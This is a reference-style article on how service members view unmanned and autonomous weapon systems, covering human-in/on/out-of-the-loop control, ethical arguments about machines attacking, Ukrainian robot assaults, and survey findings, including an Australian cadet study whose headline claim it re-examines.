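# Military Attitudes to Unmanned Systems in Offensive Combat and Alongside Manned Platforms

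## Machines, missions and degrees of human control

An unmanned, or uncrewed, system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard. People steer some remotely, others run on their own software, and many combine the two. Armed forces use unmanned systems to keep watch, carry supplies, clear mines and, increasingly, attack.

Many service members who work with unmanned systems will gladly send a robot to deal with a bomb but think that attacking an enemy needs a human. Some also dislike flying, driving or sailing close to unmanned vehicles. Researchers have measured these views mostly in the United States and Australia, so findings about "the military" usually concern one of those two countries. Survey answers are hard to interpret without knowing which machine the respondent had in mind, what it was doing, and who could stop it.

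Unmanned weapons are much older than drones. Navies have laid mines for centuries, and a mine needs no human decision at the moment it explodes. Self-propelled torpedoes appeared in the 1860s, and by 1943 both Germany and the United States had torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a propeller. Machines can now do a wider range of jobs and work for longer without help.

### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

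The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft controls it from elsewhere. For example, a pilot and a sensor operator fly the American Reaper by data link from a ground station that may be on another continent. They study the video, and one of them releases the weapon. The chain of human decisions looks much like that in an aircraft with its crew on board.

An automated system carries out a task by following rules that people set in advance. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle before it strikes). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that in earlier versions, an operator flew the munition for most of its journey, selected a target, and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system could then chase that target even if the radio link failed.

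The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, arguably met that definition as early as the 1990s, according to Just Security. The people who launch it choose the area it searches and the type of target, but not the particular radar it destroys.

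These words are also used in another way, which causes a good deal of confusion. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report that academic writers often use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. By those definitions the Harpy is automated, because it follows fixed rules. The American definitions are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than the sophistication of the technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The operator's role is the more useful test for attitudes to attack, since many service members object to who chooses the target, not to how sophisticated the software is.

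A single machine can also be autonomous in one respect and not in another. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and detonate by themselves, but people do the targeting. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets by itself, but its trigger is not autonomous. So a soldier who says she is comfortable with "autonomous vehicles" may be thinking only of a truck that drives itself, in which case researchers cannot infer her view of a truck that shoots.

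### One target, three positions for the human

Writers usually describe human control by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the three labels that most later writers use.

Four things have to happen before an armed drone can destroy an armoured vehicle parked under some trees. A sensor has to register an object (detection). A person or a program has to conclude that the object is an enemy armoured vehicle and not a tractor (identification). A person or a program has to decide whether to strike it now, given who else is nearby (decision). Then the weapon has to hit the vehicle (attack).

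With a human *in* the loop, software may detect targets and propose an identification, but a person must approve the strike before it goes ahead. The person does not have to steer the weapon until impact, and the machine may well operate on its own again after approval. Just Security notes that when Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal.

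With a human *on* the loop, the machine goes through all four steps by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take control. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not. Since the 1970s, navies have relied on guns that work roughly this way, such as the American Phalanx. The crew sets the criteria for firing in advance because an incoming missile may leave too little time for anyone to approve each shot.

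With a human *out* of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. The last human act is launching the weapon into an area, before it detects a target. Russia's V2U loitering munition reportedly works this way and can find, select and strike targets where jamming has cut off all radio control. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, dates the V2U to February 2025. A person still influences the outcome by choosing the place, the time and the type of target, but never sees the individual target.

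The American definition of an autonomous weapon system includes any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. People who say they oppose "autonomous weapons" often seem to picture only weapons that no one is supervising.

It is hard to define what counts as *selecting* a target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it separates such weapons from software that only advises and from weapons sent against a target that a human chose beforehand. A human can also choose a group of objects as the target. In September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts worked on the understanding that a human has chosen the target when the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation, such as "those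 six tanks", but not when the machine picks from a class of objects, such as "any tank". Just Security offers a case between these two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is not clear that a human has still chosen the targets.

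DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop the concept of the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli argues that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how one draws it, using a car's adaptive cruise control as an example. If the loop is the whole task of driving, a driver who has switched on cruise control is in it, since she steers and can turn the system off. If the loop is only the keeping of speed and distance, she is on it, watching the system.

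DiNapoli finds the same problem with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the semi-autonomous jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the pilot would be "essentially calling plays" for the unmanned aircraft, as a coach does in American football. One could describe that pilot as on the loop, but DiNapoli points out that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

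This makes attitudes harder to measure, because two pilots can both tell a researcher that they accept a "human on the loop" and have quite different machines in mind. The labels still work tolerably well if a questionnaire explains what the person can do and when, as the example of the vehicle under the trees is meant to do, but results from a study that uses the phrase alone deserve more caution.

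The labels also leave out how well the person does the job. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. American diplomats, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends exercises little or no judgment. Partly for this reason, US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, both stress that this does not require a human in the loop.

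### Dangerous support work and offensive combat

The task matters as much as the degree of control. Hazardous support tasks put people at risk but are not attacks. They include disposing of bombs, clearing mines, scouting, and driving supplies along a road that the enemy may be watching. Using a machine for these tasks is easy to justify because if something goes wrong, the unit loses equipment rather than a person. Offensive combat means seeking out and attacking an enemy. Defence belongs in neither group, since a ship's gun that shoots down a missile, for example, uses force but is not used to seek out an enemy.

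Protecting one's own soldiers is at least as strong a reason to send a robot to storm a trench as to send one to clear a minefield, since attacking is dangerous too. Someone who accepts robots in support roles such as mine clearance but rejects them in attack must therefore hold some further belief, perhaps about killing or about what machines are able to judge.

Reconnaissance can be hard to separate from attack. Suppose an unarmed drone finds an artillery battery and passes on its position, and a crewed jet bombs the battery ten minutes later. The drone did the detection, and perhaps the identification, for an attack, though most people would call its work scouting. How much it contributed depends on what it sent. Raw video leaves a human analyst to identify what it shows. An image marked "artillery" does part of the analyst's job, and a ranked list of targets with coordinates does most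 of it. If the label is wrong, the pilot may have no good way of noticing.

Rules written around weapons tend to miss the ways unarmed systems contribute to attacks. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, however autonomous they are, so the directive doesn't cover a scout that only finds targets. Other support tasks can also become part of an attack. A robot that clears mines from a road to a village is doing protective work, but it is taking part in an assault if it clears a lane for the attacking force. Respondents will usually approve if a survey asks whether unmanned systems should do "reconnaissance" or "mine clearance", but their answers won't show which kind of use they imagined.

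### Five things a study can measure

"Support for unmanned systems" can stand for at least five different things, and studies do not always say which one they measured.

Moral approval is the judgment that it is right, or at least permissible, to use a machine for a given task. Confidence is the belief that the machine can complete the mission. Trust is the willingness to rely on it when its failure would have serious consequences. Researchers define trust differently, and some include confidence in it, so readers need to check each study's wording. A stated preference is the option a person says they would choose, usually in an imagined scenario. Actual use is what people do with the machine once they have it, which has to be observed or logged because a questionnaire cannot capture it.

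A hypothetical Corporal Dunn leads a small infantry team and has just received a tracked robot with a machine gun. On a scale from 1 to 7, she gives it a 6 for moral approval because she sees no great difference between this gun and any other, and she has to approve each burst of fire. She also gives it a 6 for confidence, having watched it hit nearly everything on the range. She gives it only a 2 for trust and will not walk in front of it, because a single mistake might kill somebody in her team. When asked, she says she would rather have a crewed vehicle in support. But on a three-week exercise she takes the robot on most of her patrols because the crewed vehicle is never available.

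Dunn would seem enthusiastic about the robot if a researcher asked her only about morality, but sceptical if the only question were which vehicle she preferred. The exercise log would correctly show that she uses the robot regularly, but this is more because vehicles are scarce than because of her opinion of it. She prefers the crewed vehicle to the robot, but nobody has asked her whether she would prefer the robot to no support at all.

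The distinctions matter in practice because different things would change each answer. A better safety record might raise Dunn's trust, but it would do little to persuade a colleague who thinks it wrong for a machine to kill and who may already believe that the machine shoots well.

### Whose attitudes

Five groups supply most of the evidence, and they would meet these machines in very different ways.

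Cadets are officers in training, at service academies or in university programmes. They appear often in studies partly because researchers can reach them in large numbers. In a few years they may command units that have armed robots, but most have never been in combat, so their answers are largely predictions about themselves.

Soldiers would work close to the machines, driving in the same convoy as an unmanned truck, carrying and launching small drones, or advancing with an armed robot on their flank. If the robot fired in the wrong direction, it could hit them.

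A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is certified to direct air strikes near friendly troops. The controller locates enemy and friendly troops, describes the target to the pilot, and clears the pilot to release the weapon. The aircraft may be a crewed jet or an unmanned Reaper, so the choice between the two is a practical one for JTACs. A misunderstanding between controller and pilot can lead to a bomb hitting the controller's own side.

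Fighter pilots would share airspace with unmanned aircraft and, if the Collaborative Combat Aircraft work as the Air Force intends, would direct them in flight. Missions under discussion for these jets include air-to-air combat, ground strikes, reconnaissance and jamming. A pilot would have to give them tasks that another pilot in the formation does today, while flying close enough to risk a collision.

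Senior officers would seldom use this equipment themselves. But they help decide what a service buys, they write the doctrine, and they authorise deployments, so their doubts can keep a system from reaching anyone else on the list. They are also accountable for what goes wrong, though they are usually far away when it happens.

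## The claim that offensive combat needs a human

An officer who would send a robot to clear mines but never to storm a trench believes that attacking takes something a machine does not have. As an argument, her view runs roughly as follows:

1. Attacking an enemy requires some quality, X.
2. Machines lack X.
3. No arrangement of people around the machine can supply X.
4. So only humans can carry out attacks.

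The argument depends heavily on its step about the people around the machine. Most armed robots have a person who steers them, approves their shots or at least launches them. If a robot with poor judgement has an operator with good judgement, it is not obvious what the attack lacks.

People also mean different things by X, which may be battlefield judgement, the moral standing to kill, someone to hold responsible, or a share in the danger. "Can" in the conclusion means "are able to" if X is judgement, and something closer to "are allowed to" otherwise.

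### Battlefield judgement

Attackers look for the enemy on ground they did not choose, among people they may know nothing about. The law of armed conflict requires them to tell fighters from civilians, and to hold back if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose a man crawls out of a bombed dugout with one arm raised. He may be surrendering with the other arm broken, or about to throw a grenade. An experienced soldier looks at his face, remembers what his comrades did a minute ago, and makes a guess she could defend afterwards. Weighing civilian harm against military gain is probably harder still for a machine, because the gain depends on the commander's plan and sensors cannot measure it. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) cites six works to support the view that robots may not be able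 to make the distinctions the law requires.

Some soldiers have similar doubts. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, in 2023 and 2024. The soldiers worried that autonomous weapons would not adapt to unexpected situations. Some wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and others would accept no chance of friendly fire.

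But soldiers get this wrong too, sometimes terribly. They can be tired, or furious about a friend's death, and they may fire early because waiting could kill them, whereas a robot can take the risk of waiting. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has worked on software that would hold an armed robot to the laws of war. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina describe the aim as engineering "ethical safeguards". If a machine ever made fewer of these mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, the demand for good judgement would favour the machine.

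Defenders of human judgement can reply that tests mostly measure how a machine handles situations its designers anticipated, while war keeps producing situations they didn't. They can add that a software fault, unlike one soldier's misreading, is repeated in every copy of the robot. These are good reasons for caution now but weaker reasons for a permanent rule, because better software and testing could gradually address them.

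Many American civilians seem to object conditionally in this way. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment, found that attitudes to "killer robots" depended on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) cites a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

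### Moral standing to kill

Some people would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. They think killing in war is tolerable only if someone who understands what it is to take a life has decided to kill that particular person. When a machine matches a pattern and fires, they argue, the target dies without anyone having considered him. Philosophers often express this objection in terms of human dignity. Service members also raise moral worries. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Military Witnesses* reports that Frank Kelley, then the US Navy official responsible for unmanned systems, told Congress that "our young people are really concerned" about the ethics of using them.

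It is hard to say, though, what the target gains from being killed by a human. Gunners who shell a wood because the enemy is probably in it do not consider the particular men they kill, and may never learn that those men existed. Armies have long fought this way. If dignity requires individual consideration, a lot of ordinary artillery fire violates it.

One reply is that somebody decided to kill whoever was in that wood and could have refused, whereas when a machine searches for targets, no person makes the final choice of what to attack. This only partly saves the argument, because it requires a human to decide on each attack rather than consider each victim. A person who launches a self-guiding munition into a particular valley for twenty minutes has arguably made such a decision. The dispute is then about how large an area, and how long a search, one human decision can cover.

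Verdiesen and colleagues tested whether people who work in defence see a difference in dignity between attacks by human-operated and autonomous drones. They gave 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military, a story about a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. An armed drone protecting the convoy detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing the four people in the car and five children playing near the road. In one version of the story, humans operated the drone. In the other two it was autonomous, and in one of those it also weighed the pros and cons before deciding.

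Respondents then rated the statement that the drone's actions respected human dignity, from 0 to 100. The average was 36 for the human-operated drone, 28 for the autonomous one and 24 for the one that deliberated. The human-operated drone scored highest, but its score was still low, and the five children's deaths are a more likely reason for that than autonomy. In a separate sample of 294 civilians, the scores hardly differed (29, 31 and 31).

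### Someone to hold responsible

If an autonomous weapon attacked a wedding party, the programmers would not have intended it and perhaps could not have foreseen it, the commander would not have chosen the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. *Inside Unmanned Systems* reported that Jonathan Bornstein, a US Army robotics official who testified alongside Kelley, expected the question of who is responsible to become a major issue.

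Armies could settle much of this in advance, however, by ruling that whoever orders the deployment is responsible for the result. Commanders are already responsible for weapons that they cannot predict in every detail. People also seem to have little trouble assigning blame. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports a 2007 online survey with 430 usable responses, including 127 from people with military experience. When a robot under a soldier's control made a lethal error, 85% of the military respondents held the soldier significantly or very significantly responsible. When the robot was autonomous, 72% held its designer responsible to that degree, 71% held higher-level military authorities responsible, and only 33% held the robot responsible.

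Defenders of the argument are right that blaming a person does not make that person guilty. A commander imprisoned despite taking every reasonable precaution is a scapegoat. For crimes that require intent or recklessness, there may be nobody to convict. The gap in responsibility is smaller for compensation and military discipline, where institutions often hold people liable for things they did not personally choose. Armies also keep using ordinary weapons, even though these sometimes malfunction and kill people without anyone being at fault.

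The Dutch result is more puzzling, because respondents blamed the drone slightly more when humans operated it (23 out of 100) than when it was autonomous (15 and 18). They were rating the statement "The drone is to blame for the action", so they may have counted the operators as part of the drone. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether they saw a gap in responsibility.

### Shared risk

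Some moralists think soldiers on opposite sides are permitted to kill each other because they threaten each other. An attacker in no danger looks more like an executioner. Verdiesen and colleagues mention another argument, that distance removes a psychological barrier to killing because remote operators see less of the opponent's face. Troops on the ground may care about shared danger for a different reason, and some strike controllers have said they want pilots who run risks with them.

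One argument against this claim is that a commander who can take a position without losing anyone ought to do so. The philosopher Bradley Strawser has argued on similar grounds that armed forces have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. Commanders have always looked for ways to attack without being hit, such as the longbow. Danger also doesn't reliably make people more careful, since a frightened soldier may shoot first. In the Georgia Tech survey, 83% of military respondents counted saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of robots.

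Someone who values shared risk can instead make the political argument that leaders will start wars more readily if their own side has few casualties to fear. Of the same military respondents, 62% thought robots would make wars easier to start. They may well be right, which is a serious reason for legislatures to watch how governments use these weapons. But the argument applies to anything that lowers casualties, including body armour, and does not show that a particular attack needs a human in it. Pilots also have professional interests in this argument, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to think it false.

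### Torpedoes, automatic guns and the Reaper

Armed forces already accept weapons that cast doubt on each of these arguments. The table shows what people contribute in each case. For comparison, it also includes a munition that finds its own target.

| Case | Human judgement | A human decides to kill | Someone answers for it | Attacker shares the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo or cruise missile after launch | Before launch | Yes, at launch | Yes, whoever ordered the launch | Submarine crew, yes; distant missile crew, hardly |
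| Ship's gun firing automatically | In setting the firing criteria | Seldom arises, as the target is usually a missile | Yes, the captain | Yes, the crew is aboard |
| Reaper flown from another continent | Yes, through video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assault by remotely controlled ground robots | Yes, through video | Yes | Yes | Little, depending on distance |
| Munition that finds its own target | In choosing the area and type of target | Disputed | Disputed | Usually little |

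Once a torpedo has left its tube, it may run for several minutes without further human judgement. People rarely describe this as a machine attacking by itself, because the captain judged the situation just before launch. So anyone who demands human judgement but accepts torpedoes must allow that the judgement can come before launch. This concession weakens their position, since an opponent will ask why the same reasoning does not cover a munition that circles for two hours. The best answer is that weapons differ in how much can change between the judgement and the strike. A bunker will still be in the same place when a cruise missile arrives, although a bus may have stopped beside it. A homing torpedo may turn towards a different ship, and a munition searching a valley may find people whom nobody knew about at launch.

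If a captain can be held responsible for the Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun that picks its own targets, a commander could presumably be held responsible for an attacking weapon that does the same. The usual distinction between defence and attack can't be the whole difference, because plenty of people who accept the Phalanx would object to a gun that defended a base by automatically shooting at people who approached. The Phalanx is easier to accept because it normally fires at missiles over open water, where there are few civilians to mistake for a missile, and because its crew can predict fairly well what it will do.

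The Reaper's human crew identifies the target, decides to kill and can face a court martial afterwards. The crew sees the target through a camera, which can miss what is happening just outside the frame, so its judgement may be worse than that of someone on the spot, but it is still human judgement. The only thing wholly missing is danger to the crew. Anyone who rejects the Reaper because its crew is safe should also have doubts about a cruise missile fired from a ship hundreds of miles away.

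### Robot assaults in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have recently attacked positions using only ground robots and aerial drones, at least during the assault itself. Before these attacks, one could say that aircraft and missiles were special cases, and that taking ground from an enemy still required soldiers to advance on it.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* reported that the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard announced its first fully robotic operation in December 2024. The operation took place near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region. According to Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive*, the brigade used dozens of robotic systems with machine guns, and ground vehicles also laid and cleared mines. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* relays a Wall Street Journal account,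 based on Ukrainian footage, of what seems to be the same assault, but dates it a year later. In that account, the brigade used 50 aerial drones alongside the ground vehicles, then sent in people to secure the position, where they found Russian bodies.

In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region in the same way. NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) reports that drones and ground robots carrying explosives struck the Russian fortifications, and that when another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside surrendered to avoid being blown up. C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian drones seize Russian position without infantry engagement* reports that infantry followed the drones, so "without infantry" seems to mean that no infantry took part in the fighting.

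Later attacks varied in size and success. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators near Dobropillya in 2026 used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In November 2026 the Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, but Russian drones defeated the attack, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Russian sources therefore had reason to report the attack, and they did, according to *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (Defense Express).

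Most of the details come from the units' own press services, and the claims to be first conflict. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war", but he did not name the operation. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes a surrender near Lyman in January 2026 as probably the first to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, but the 3rd Assault Brigade had announced such a surrender six months earlier. It is fairly well established that these assaults happened, but there is less certainty about how well they worked.

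People still controlled a great deal in these assaults. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that ground robots are mostly remotely operated and that their autonomy tends to be for particular tasks, such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. 24 Канал's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* likewise describes the 28 robots near Lyman as remotely controlled. None of the reports describes a ground robot choosing whom to attack. It is less certain that people fully controlled the aerial drones, since Noone notes that both sides increasingly use autonomous ones, and some in the assaults may have guided themselves in the final seconds.

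Remote control therefore answers most of the officer's argument. A person still judges, decides to kill and can answer for it, so her demands for judgement, moral standing and responsibility give no reason to keep remotely controlled robots out of an assault. Her worry about judgement returns whenever the link fails. Radio links can be jammed, and RAND points out that fibre-optic cables, though immune to jamming, limit the robot's range and can break. If engineers respond by letting the robot carry on alone, software would have to recognise when an enemy soldier is trying to surrender, and all three objections would apply again.

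Of the arguments that offensive combat needs a human, only the demand for shared risk still applies to remotely controlled systems, and its force depends on the operator's distance from the front. According to RAND, Russia can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, so an operator at the end of a short cable may be in considerable danger. An operator using a satellite link can be much further away.

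It is easy to exaggerate how common these assaults are. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, but UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* counts supply runs and evacuations along with combat. Robots can also fight defensively. One held an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with a remote operator firing its machine gun, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). RAND expects support work to remain the robots' main contribution for the foreseeable future, mostly because of rough terrain and vulnerable control links. These practical limits would remain even if nobody had a moral objection.

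### How acceptance varies with the task

Moshkina and Arkin asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. The figures below are the percentages of military respondents who agreed that each use was acceptable.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under human control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
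| Average of six roles | 87 | 79 | 55 |
| Reconnaissance | 92 | 92 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 61 | 32 |
| Open warfare on foreign territory | 84 | 76 | 50 |

For reconnaissance, the kind of machine made little difference. In open warfare, replacing the soldier with a remotely controlled robot lowered acceptance by 8 percentage points, and making the robot autonomous lowered it by another 26. The respondents evidently cared more about who makes the decision than about shared risk, since remote control already removes the soldier from danger but accounted for the smaller drop. Moshkina and Arkin's figures for direct combat, which cover all respondents together, follow much the same pattern, with 81% accepting a soldier, 68% a remotely controlled robot and 40% an autonomous one.

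Only 32% accepted an autonomous robot for crowd control, even though this role isn't offensive combat. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people are wary of robots using force around non-combatants. The open warfare figures are not closely comparable with the others, however, because that question, unlike those about roles, mentioned taking human life.

The sample is another reason for caution. People volunteered after seeing magazine articles, online posts and handouts, and about half of those with military experience had also done robotics research, which may have made them friendlier to robots than the average soldier. Of the 87 people whose responses were too incomplete to include, 43% stopped when the questions about acceptable roles and situations began. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, real acceptance in 2007 was probably lower than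 the survey found.

The Dutch experiment is more recent and isolates the effect of autonomy better, though its respondents were also recruited through colleagues who passed on a link. Average trust in the drone was 41 out of 100 when humans operated it and 30 when it was autonomous. Agreement that its actions were worrying was 53 with human operators and around 70 with autonomy. The drone in the story was defending a convoy, so unease about autonomous killing is not confined to attack. A study would have to vary both the mission and the operator to show how much an offensive mission adds to that unease.

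Soldiers' views in the American survey by Mezzacappa and colleagues ranged from never using a lethal autonomous weapon to letting it identify and engage targets by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detection, and did not regard robots as substitutes for human fighters. Australian cadets, too, became less willing to deploy with robots as the machines became more independent.

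Civilian surveys give a rough comparison. Galliott and Wyatt report that in a 2015 online poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, 85% of respondents said lethal autonomous weapons should not be used for offensive purposes, and 67% supported a ban. The most common reason was that only humans should decide to end a life. The question was about autonomous weapons, so the 85% does not measure opposition to a Reaper or a robot with an operator.

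In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much the machine did alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force in particular. Across all six uses, though, this belief made little difference, and whether people saw AI as beneficial mattered most.

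## Willingness to deploy with armed robots

A service member may find a weapon morally acceptable and still not want to serve next to it. The largest study of whether future officers would serve next to armed robots is Galliott and Wyatt's survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, conducted in early 2019. Of the trainees, 45% were from the Army, 33% from the Air Force and 22% from the Navy. Almost all were between 18 and 24 years old, and just over a quarter were women.

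### Four robots, each more independent

Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The cadets considered four "potentially lethal robots", whose descriptions appear in Galliott and Wyatt's *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021). The cadets saw only the descriptions, but short names make the robots easier to tell apart:

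- The *remote-controlled* robot needs a human operator for every function.
- The *part-automated* robot also has human operators, but performs some preprogrammed functions by itself.
- The *area-limited* robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force inside a predefined area, without direct human oversight.
- The *self-directed* robot imitates human-level decision-making. It creates and completes its own tasks in any environment, needs no human input, and learns from its mistakes.

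The table gives the responses as percentages. Figures marked "about" are calculations from other numbers that Galliott and Wyatt report.

| Robot | Willing or somewhat willing | Unsure | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | about 94 | about 3 | 3.3 |
| Part-automated | about 87 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Area-limited | 51.7 | 16.6 | about 32 |
| Self-directed | about 53, including the unsure | – | about 47 |

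Willingness fell by about 35 percentage points between the part-automated robot and the area-limited one, which is the first to decide on force without human oversight. Automation itself bothered few cadets. A slim majority (51.7%) were willing to some degree to deploy with the area-limited robot, but only 15.8% of cadets chose "willing", while 35.9% chose "somewhat willing".

Uncertainty more than doubled at the same point, from 6.8% to 16.6%. Galliott and Wyatt write that it "rose 16.6 percent from 6.8 percent", which must mean a rise to 16.6%, not a rise of 16.6 points to 23.4%. Only 16.4% of Army cadets were unsure, and a smaller share of Air Force cadets, so a total of 23.4% would require nearly half of the midshipmen to have been unsure.

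Cadets who read the four descriptions in sequence could see the robots becoming more independent, and some may have felt they ought to become less willing. Moshkina and Arkin guarded against this in their 2007 survey by giving randomly chosen respondents the questions in reverse order. Acceptance still fell as autonomy rose, so question order probably doesn't explain much of the drop in Australia either.

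### Did most cadets refuse the self-directed robot?

Galliott and Wyatt say so. They call the self-directed robot the only one with which a majority would not deploy, and they conclude that "a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous" lethal weapons. But the figures they give for each service do not support this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force. No mix of those three numbers can average more than 50%. Weighting them by the size of each service gives:

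(0.22 × 41.9) + (0.45 × 48.2) + (0.33 × 50) ≈ 47.4%

So unless the service figures are themselves misprints, slightly under half of the cadets were unwilling.

The most likely explanation is that Galliott and Wyatt counted the unsure cadets as reluctant. They do this in an endnote about the area-limited robot, which says that 189 of 365 Army cadets, almost 52%, "expressed discomfort". That total includes the 16.4% who were unsure, and without them it is about 35%. Counted in the same way, a majority very probably did feel discomfort about the self-directed robot, because only about 3% of all cadets would need to have been unsure for the total to pass half. Most cadets did not declare themselves willing, but that group includes the unsure cadets, who did not refuse.

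Press coverage repeated the stronger claim. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reported that most trainee officers were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the robots most able to act alone. In the United States, Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) repeated the phrase "significant majority" and added that "frontline military personnel" were more apprehensive than their commanders. But the respondents were students, and Galliott and Wyatt did not survey any commanders.

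A further problem with treating the self-directed robot as the test of attitudes to autonomous weapons is that the area-limited robot may be one too. Galliott and Wyatt say that the self-directed robot meets common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon, and they class the area-limited robot as semi-autonomous. But the area-limited robot need not wait for a person before it uses force, so it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It also seems to fit a definition quoted in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, of a weapon platform that analyses its environment and decides whether to fire "without human supervision or guidance". Israel's Harpy, which searches a chosen area for enemy radars, is much closer to the area-limited robot than to the self-directed one.

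The self-directed robot invents its own tasks, goes anywhere, takes no human input and changes its behaviour as it learns. An officer could be enthusiastic about autonomous weapons and still not want one that assigns itself missions, since no commander could plan around it. Because the description changes all of these features at once, the responses cannot show which of them put the cadets off. The area-limited robot is closer to what armies might buy, and roughly 52% of the cadets were in favour of it, 32% were against and the rest were unsure.

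### Army, Navy and Air Force

Army cadets were the most wary of the area-limited robot. Among them, 14% were flatly unwilling to deploy with it, compared with 9.3% in the Air Force and 7.8% in the Navy. Only about 48% of Army cadets were willing or somewhat willing, so the overall majority in favor depended on the other two services. Navy midshipmen were notably more willing than Army and Air Force cadets to deploy with the part-automated robot, but more uncertain about the two most independent robots.

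Galliott and Wyatt also write that opposition to all four robots was highest in the Army. This seems to conflict with their figures for the self-directed robot, which are slightly higher for the Air Force (50%) than for the Army (48.2%), unless they are counting only the cadets who chose "unwilling" outright.

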